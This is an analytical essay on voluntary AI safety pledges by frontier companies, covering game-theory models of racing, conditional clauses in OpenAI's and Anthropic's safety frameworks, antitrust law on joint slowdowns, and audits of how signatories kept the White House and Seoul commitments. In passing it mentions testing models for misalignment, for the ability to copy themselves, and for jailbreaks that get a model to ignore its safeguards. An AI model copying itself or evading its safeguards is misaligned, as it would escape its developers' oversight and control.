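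In that middle range, a greater danger to the company itself can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At a 50% risk of disaster, a company facing a safe rival earns about 76 by skipping precautions and 51 by being safe, so it skips them however much it trusts the rival. At a 70% risk, skipping them earns only about 46, so the company prefers to be safe if it is at least 81% sure its rival will be safe too.

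Han and colleagues then let companies commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both companies agree to it. If one company breaks it, either the other company or an outside institution slows the violator down. A company that retaliates may slow itself down too. Nobody punishes a company that openly declines to commit.

When the risk was low, companies that declined to commit and took risks came to dominate the model. Across much of the middle range of risk, the most successful companies made commitments, kept them and punished partners that broke theirs. At higher risks, safe companies did well without any commitment. The option to commit reduced unsafe behaviour where that was desirable, without discouraging risk-taking where it counts as beneficial in the model. But some companies that broke their commitments survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just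 as much.

The model measures benefit by the racing companies' own earnings, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. A race that benefits both companies at a 30% risk of disaster may be terrible for the public. The result also depends on punishment for broken promises, which none of the joint pledges provides for.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies binding rules, not pledges, for two companies that share revenue instead of competing. One builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each benefits from the other's safety work and would like the other to do more.

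A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a rule can help both companies. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units it contributes. Without a rule, each contributes half a unit, receives 1, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75. If the law makes each contribute a full unit, each receives 2, spends 1 and keeps 1. Both are better off because each knows the other has to do its share.

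A weaker rule can make the product less safe than having no rule. Suppose the law requires the finished product to reach only 0.9 units of safety, and holds responsible only the company that adapts the model. The builder can then contribute nothing and still get a product with 0.9 units, because the other company must do all the work. Without any rule, the product would have had 1 unit.

In their fuller model, Laufer and colleagues found that rules binding both companies at suitable levels worked as a commitment device, while weak rules on the adapting company alone could reduce safety. This shows why a company might want a law that binds it, and why its request for one may be sincere. The model doesn't show that direct competitors would welcome such rules, since a competitor may gain when another company falls behind.

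### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies that wanted assurance could promise to be careful as long as their rivals are too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks contain such conditions, but the conditions work in opposite directions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strict safeguards but allows OpenAI to relax them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If every company had this clause and followed it, none could undercut the others' safeguards.

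In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Anthropic made a more controversial change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its first policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise was never quite unconditional, because the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. According to Semafor, an executive explained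 that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes the new approach as a response to a collective action problem and sets out three cases. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can roughly replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

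- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its own model as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
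- **One competitor has a better method.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's commitment for when its competitors are careful is almost exactly a strategy for an assurance game. Its weak point is that all of them must be careful, so a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. The commitment for when Anthropic is ahead is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the further ahead a leader is, the more room it has to take precautions.

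A company often won't know how careful its rivals are. In that case, OpenAI's clause leaves its strict safeguards in place because it has not confirmed that any rival is careless, while Anthropic's leaves the company following its own plan because it has not confirmed that all its rivals are careful. Anthropic's plan still includes published risk reports and some outside review, and an April revision clarified that the company might pause in other cases too. But if two companies each wait for proof that the other is careful, neither has to act first.

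The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. In an assurance game this does serious damage, because when a company known for caution withdraws a promise, its rivals have less reason to expect caution from anybody.

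### Calls to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, people at several companies began using much the same terms to discuss slowing down. Within five weeks, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in July.

Later that month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

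One of them, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason that closely matches the assurance explanation. He signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. But the employees signed for themselves, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

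Two days after the statement appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI did so in part when it paused some of its model work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was not following its closest rival.

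A company that slows down alone doesn't always get the 0 in the example. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. Pausing some work also sets a company back much less than stopping would, and Axios reported that neither company was stopping.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities. He wrote that Anthropic had always tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If that worked well enough, a company that was careful alone would win customers. If it earned 3 in the example instead of 0, being careful would be the better choice whatever its rival did, and nobody would need a pledge. Amodei's call for a slower pace suggests that he no longer thought such competition was enough. White reported in *AI leaders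 support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him.

### Which game the companies are in

These statements are good evidence that many people in the industry would like everyone to slow down, but they don't show that each company would slow down if its rivals did. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also sincerely recommend care for everyone, because it earns 4 when both are careful and 2 when both are fast, but it would still go fast itself.

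Wildeford calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma because those that ignore safety can move faster, spend less and take market share from those that don't. But this is also true in an assurance game, where a fast company earns 3 while its careful rival earns 0. Which game the companies are in depends on whether each gains more from being fast alone or from being careful together. Executives may have a private estimate of that difference, but outsiders can't observe it.

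Whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the safety measure. A company that warns its rivals about a new kind of attack gives up very little, and benefits if they warn it in return. Securing model weights better costs more, but it also protects the company's own property. Companies would be much more tempted to avoid delaying a finished model for three months, especially OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepare to sell shares to the public. The first two measures may well be assurance games, and the delay a prisoner's dilemma.

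The answer may also differ between companies. Suppose one would earn 3 by being fast alone and the other would earn 5. The company that would earn 5 goes fast whatever its rival does. The rival would have preferred to be careful, but it can predict this and goes fast too. In a group of six, one company that goes fast regardless could spoil a pledge that the other five meant to keep.

A company that only doubts its rivals' intentions needs information about them, whereas one that expects cheating to be advantageous needs enforcement. What the companies ask for gives some indication of which problem they face. They have been content with voluntary arrangements for sharing safety practices, and OpenAI promised to work with other frontier developers on common standards "with or without government support". In their statement, however, the employees turned to the government for help with slowing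 down, which suggests that they did not expect promises alone to hold when a launch was at stake.

### What companies seeking assurance would put in a pledge

If a rival breaks its word, a careful signatory's earnings in the example fall from 4 to 0. It should therefore want a participation threshold, so that it isn't bound while its main rivals stay out. It should also want common limits on risk, or at least comparable ones. Above all, it should want to check what the others are doing and accept the same checks on itself, whereas a company that signs for publicity would rather have no checks.

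The joint pledges contain little of this. Under the September 2026 accord, outside auditors report their findings to the audited company's own board, so rivals learn nothing that would help them trust the company unless it publishes those findings. The Paris Call comes closer, with plans for common evaluations and published findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further on their own in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results. Each company learned things about the other's models that it could not have learned from a signed commitment. They tested models that were already on the market, so neither company gained a say in what the other released next.

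The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's most developed attempt at this kind of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after signing the White House commitments, which committed them to establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on testing and safety frameworks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

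The Frontier Model Forum does best at sharing information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The agreement goes beyond a general promise because it gives engineers who find a problem a standing way to tell their competitors. Most of what they exchange is confidential, for understandable security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the agreement has made.

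The Forum does less to set common limits or to help members check on one another. Its reports help members compare methods, but each company decides which risks it will accept. The Forum is not known to let members inspect one another or to penalise a member that ignores its own safety framework. Some of this restraint may be deliberate, because competition law limits what rivals can agree on, particularly about when to release products.

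The Forum's membership was also too narrow to give full assurance. Its six members as of May 2024 did not include xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. Under Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors, a single outsider with a highly capable model and poor safeguards would release Anthropic from the obligation. A member that suspects another of cutting corners can raise the matter at a meeting, but it has no agreed way to check whether the suspicion is right.

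## When a joint pledge counts as an agreement between competitors

Competition law may forbid the kind of promise that would most reassure careful AI companies, such as a promise by all of them to delay their next models. Suppose two companies each plan to release a better chatbot in March. If they agree to wait until September, both can keep selling their old chatbots for six months without fear of losing customers to each other. Their customers wait six more months for a better chatbot, whether the companies agreed to the delay for safety or for profit.

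The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which means examining an agreement's actual effects on competition. Customers who win a private case receive three times their losses, so an agreement that cost ten million subscribers $5 each could cost the companies $150 million.

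### From parallel conduct to agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when companies have agreed on something. A company may lawfully watch a rival and copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how this can spread safety practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. If each company decides on its own to adopt the practice, there is no agreement.

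The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Telephone and internet customers had sued the large regional phone companies, which had mostly stayed out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company had an obvious reason of its own to stay in its own territory.

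Lawyers call evidence of an agreement beyond the parallel conduct itself "plus factors". They include private contacts between the companies and conduct that would make no business sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices. Every letter listed all eight recipients, so each distributor knew what the manager was asking of the others. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from their compliance, without proof that they had talked to one another.

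A joint pledge makes it easier for a plaintiff to show that an agreement exists, because the companies have signed the same document. The dispute is then about what they agreed to do and whether it restrains competition. *Twombly* matters more for any unwritten agreement, such as an understanding that no company will do more than the text requires.

### Protection for lobbying, and its limits

Rivals may act together to ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), a case about a railroad campaign against truckers, and in *Pennington* (1965) extended it to lobbying executive officials. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, AI companies can jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development.

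The doctrine does not cover a sham, such as a baseless legal filing meant only to obstruct a rival. It also generally does not allow companies to impose on the market what they are asking the government to impose. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that they could lobby for higher fees but could not organise a boycott to get them. By the same reasoning, AI companies could ask for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, but agreeing to stop work until Congress passed one would be much riskier.

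Private standard-setting also gets less protection from antitrust law than lobbying does. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private association's meeting with supporters who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to treat the vote as lobbying.

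Government approval does not by itself exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court ruled that the officials' knowledge or approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. President Trump's signature on the 2026 accord therefore does not exempt it from the Sherman Act.

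Congress has authorised some agreements between competitors. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under certain voluntary agreements, if they and the government follow a procedure that involves the Attorney General. The White House is not known to have used that procedure for the accord.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, so competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

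Safety can still count in an agreement's favor if it makes a product better for buyers. Suppose business customers can't judge whether an AI model is secure, and a common test would give them enough confidence to buy. The companies could defend the test as good for competition. They would find it much harder to defend a joint delay on the ground that it protects non-customers from a cyberattack. The collective action problem is most serious for non-customers, since no customer pays a company to protect them.

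### How the law affects the wording of a pledge

A lawyer advising a cautious signatory would prefer a government to convene the pledge. That leaves less room for a secret bargain and makes it easier to present the signing as part of a public policy discussion, though it doesn't make the pledge immune from antitrust law. The lawyer would also want each company to promise something about its own conduct, and would keep prices, release dates and limits on development out of the text.

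Governments or the European Commission brought the companies together for all six of the main joint pledges. The Seoul pledge to hold back a model that is too dangerous affects output, but each company applies it to its own models under its own limits.

The companies' lawyers might have advised against including common limits in the pledges even if every executive wanted them. The lack of such limits is therefore weaker evidence that the companies were not seeking assurance, and weaker support for the cheap-talk explanation.

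Suppose an observer thinks the companies are equally likely to want assurance or only publicity. Suppose also that, without competition law, they would produce a text with no common limits 20% of the time if they wanted assurance and 90% of the time if they wanted only publicity. Seeing such a text should lower her estimate that they want assurance from 50% to about 18%. If legal advice raises the 20% to 70% and the 90% to 95%, her estimate should fall only to about 42%.

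Antitrust law does not excuse every weakness in the pledges. A company can still set a strict limit for itself or publish an auditor's report, and the law is no reason to promise something as vague as "robust" controls.

### The German carmakers' agreement

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally restricted competition to make diesel cars cleaner. The companies had held technical meetings about a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, which requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

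Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on the size of the tanks that hold diesel exhaust-cleaning fluid and on how far a car should travel between refills of that fluid. They also exchanged sensitive information about their plans. This assured each company that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed. The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

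This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, without price fixing or market division, so the Commission reduced the fines. The companies could still lawfully use the same series of meetings to standardise the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and develop some software together.

The US Justice Department had brought a similar case half a century earlier, in 1969, when it accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without a trial.

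Critics of joint AI pledges worry that a common text sets a standard low enough for every signatory to accept. Whether that is a legal problem depends on whether the standard is a minimum or a maximum. Suppose that, without a pledge, four AI companies would test a new model for 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks, an average of 7. A pledge to test for at least 4 weeks changes nothing, and a minimum of 6 raises the average to 7.5. But if the companies also agree that nobody will test for more than 4 weeks, the average falls to 4, and they have done much the same as the carmakers.

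A low minimum can lead companies to test less even without an illegal agreement. If customers see only that all four companies have met the pledge, the one that tests for 10 weeks gets no credit for the 6 weeks beyond the minimum and may decide to cut them. Competition law doesn't prevent this pooling as long as each company decides for itself.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address this legal problem for sustainability standards rather than AI safety. To qualify for their safe harbour, a standard must, among other things, leave participants free to apply a higher one. An AI pledge could include a similar sentence without disadvantaging any signatory that meant to do more. There is no public evidence that the signatories of the 2026 accord agreed on a maximum. Anthropic had already promised on its own to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which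 is more than the accord calls for.

### The chatbot subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

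According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. That day, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded by agreeing. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which AI employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The Supreme Court has drawn a similar distinction between lobbying and private agreement.

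The public replies are better evidence of an agreement than the phone companies' silence in *Twombly*. As in the cinema case, each executive knew what his rivals were being asked to do. But agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing to delay a particular model, and much of what Amodei proposed depended on government support. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence of a commitment to act, and they will have to show that it harmed subscribers. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

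### The dispute over an exemption

The essay that prompted the suit set out Amodei's plan. In its second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". Huamani reports that he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it took no part in them.

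Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of work. Companies can already compare testing methods, as Altman implied, but a joint limit on how fast models improve is much harder to defend without new legal protection. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

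Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add such an exemption to a defence bill. Others were hostile, including Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

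The administration was no more sympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, a term for protecting a business from new competitors, described the companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

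A company could sincerely want both a law and an antitrust exemption, because the exemption might let it act while Congress was still debating the law. But Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption would let the companies choose the limits themselves, with no regulator to check whether those limits served the public. By November Amodei was proposing legislation that included speed limits and pacing. The companies don't need an agreement with one another if a statute sets the limits.

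The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow AI down for safety should receive special protection. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The paper quotes seven answers but doesn't give the number of people who replied, so this is only a sample of expert opinion.

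One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that weighing safety against competition would bring every other social goal into antitrust cases, and thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prohibited such weighing. That expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance more easily as technology develops. At least one expert was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

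Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Department and the Federal Trade Commission were also updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Neither the letters nor the guidelines bind private plaintiffs, so chatbot subscribers could still sue over a plan the Department had approved. The best argument for an exemption is that only Congress could rule out such suits.

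### The accord's regular meetings

Most of the September accord is fairly safe under these rules because those parts don't limit what the companies sell or when they release it. The accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises its own controls, auditors and board committee.

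The promise to meet regularly carries more risk, because the companies are supposed to agree on updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. The table shows how American law would probably treat some possible subjects. It cites the carmakers' decision, which is European, where that is the closest case.

| Subject of the meeting | Likely legal position | Closest case |
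|---|---|---|
| A joint proposal to Congress | Protected as lobbying | *Noerr* |
| Methods of detecting break-ins by models | Usually lawful if the companies share only what they need to | Carmakers' lawful technical work |
| A minimum standard for outside audits | Usually lawful if companies may exceed it and outsiders can meet it on fair terms | *Allied Tube* shows the danger of unfair exclusion |
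| A level of safety that nobody will exceed | Probably illegal | Carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning |
| Release dates or limits on training | Very risky, whatever the motive | *Professional Engineers* |

The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. That possibility would help the companies defend a proposal to Congress, but not a standard they enforced among themselves before any law passed. Outsiders could also have grounds to complain if customers began to insist on a standard that the six companies had designed around their own methods.

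The hardest practical problem is that a standard for the next generation of models requires some knowledge of what those models can do. If engineers from Google and OpenAI discuss the capabilities of unreleased models in detail, each company learns about the other's future products and perhaps when to expect them. The carmakers exchanged similar information about tanks and refill distances. The companies could reduce the risk by giving their figures to an independent body that reports only combined results, and by keeping product and sales managers out of the meetings.

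## What signatories did after signing

AI companies had been making joint promises for three years by the time of the September 2026 accord, long enough for outsiders to check whether they had kept some of them. The most thorough check covered the White House commitments of 2023.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal them, and whether it restricts access to employees who need it. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

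The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every item, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

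OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53.3% according to the results section of Wang and colleagues' paper, though different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% or 54%.

| Group | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
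| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

The first companies to sign did much better, as did the power companies that joined their climate programme early. But all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in the first round. Inflection, the only first-round company outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the second-round average, so the first round's lead comes entirely from the Forum's members. These are also some of the largest and most closely watched developers, with more staff to do safety work and write about it. The scores therefore can't show that either signing early or joining the Forum made a difference.

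Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Studying risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Applying AI to large social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

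The two averages for model weights differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, was scored inconsistently. The abstract gives an average of 17% and counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies with zero. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show that they were keeping their promise about model weights.

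### What the scores cannot show

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even if it had done what it promised. Suppose two companies each do 20 of the 30 things they promised. If one publishes evidence of 18 and the other publishes evidence of 8, the first scores 60% and the second 27%. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

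This is a particular problem for model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. A score of zero could mean poor security or sensible discretion. But companies don't have to stay completely silent, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

A company's openness can also depend on who asks for information. Researchers asked companies to report on themselves for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and most did. Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and three others did not, although Anthropic had the second-highest score for the White House commitments.

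The scores are generous in other respects, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show whether a company's work was thorough or minimal. One year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities but excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft still received full marks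 for its rewards in the later study.

Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger mentioned in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. OpenAI published results from outside red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to red-team its models. It deserves credit for the work, but the promise can't have caused it. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 and a comparison with similar companies that didn't sign, as in the studies of chemical plants. By 2024 nearly every large American developer had signed, leaving few companies for comparison.

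### One text for sixteen different businesses

Some companies scored low because the commitments didn't fit their business well. The signatories included model developers, a chip designer, a supplier of training data and several sellers of business software. A company that mainly builds products on other developers' models has few model weights of its own to protect, but it still scored zero if it published nothing about protecting them. Meta released its leading models openly at the time, so it could keep their weights secret only until release.

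Companies could also gain points from a commitment that didn't apply to them. Those that made no audio or image models received full credit for marking such content. Each got four of the 30 possible points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that made such models averaged about 84%. That was still the best result for any commitment, but the 92% in the table overstates what the companies did.

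The White House took a different approach in 2024, when it gathered companies for a pledge against sexual images made without a person's consent. Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties that reflected the platforms they ran. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of tailoring, but it takes more work, so a convener who wants many companies to sign the same text by a fixed date has a reason to avoid it.

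### Who met the Seoul deadline

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 February 2025, is easier to check. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve published frameworks. The table adds publication dates to that list.

| Record by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
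| Published one by the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft by the deadline and a full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published one in 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline seems to have changed what some companies did. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. No American law required such a document at the time, and the EU's duties for advanced models were still six months away, so it is hard to think of another reason for the timing. This is some of the best evidence that a joint pledge made companies do something they would otherwise have done later or not at all.

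Six of the twenty companies published nothing, and none is known to have been penalised for it. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on the company's devices. Inflection's business had already changed, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit.

A company may publish a framework that leaves out things it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

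METR's December 2025 list is the latest known count that covers all twenty companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of them, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a framework.

Companies that did publish frameworks can also change them. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. A company can therefore keep its promise to have a framework while weakening its requirements.

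New laws also prompted updates. xAI had been late with a voluntary promise, but it updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. It stated that the new version complied with that law (xAI, 2025).

### How reviewers rated the frameworks

The Seoul commitments let each company write its own framework, so the quality varies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the twelve published by that December. The median score was about 18%. A company with that score could have tripled it to 54% by adopting the best practice of its peers on every point.

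The reviewers also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A framework this vague fulfils the promise to publish one, but does little to help anyone check the more important promise not to release a model that is too dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in July 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Signing made no visible difference to the grades of companies that ignored the promise. Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul but published nothing, received a D-, the same grade as Alibaba, which had never signed. Mistral, which had signed, and DeepSeek, which had not, both received an F.

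These grades are the opinions of a small panel, and the institute campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact grades. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of this.

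### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a broken promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that this broke promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul.

In early April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, the document that reports such tests, when the model was ready for its full launch. By the time she spoke, Google had made the model available to all its free users.

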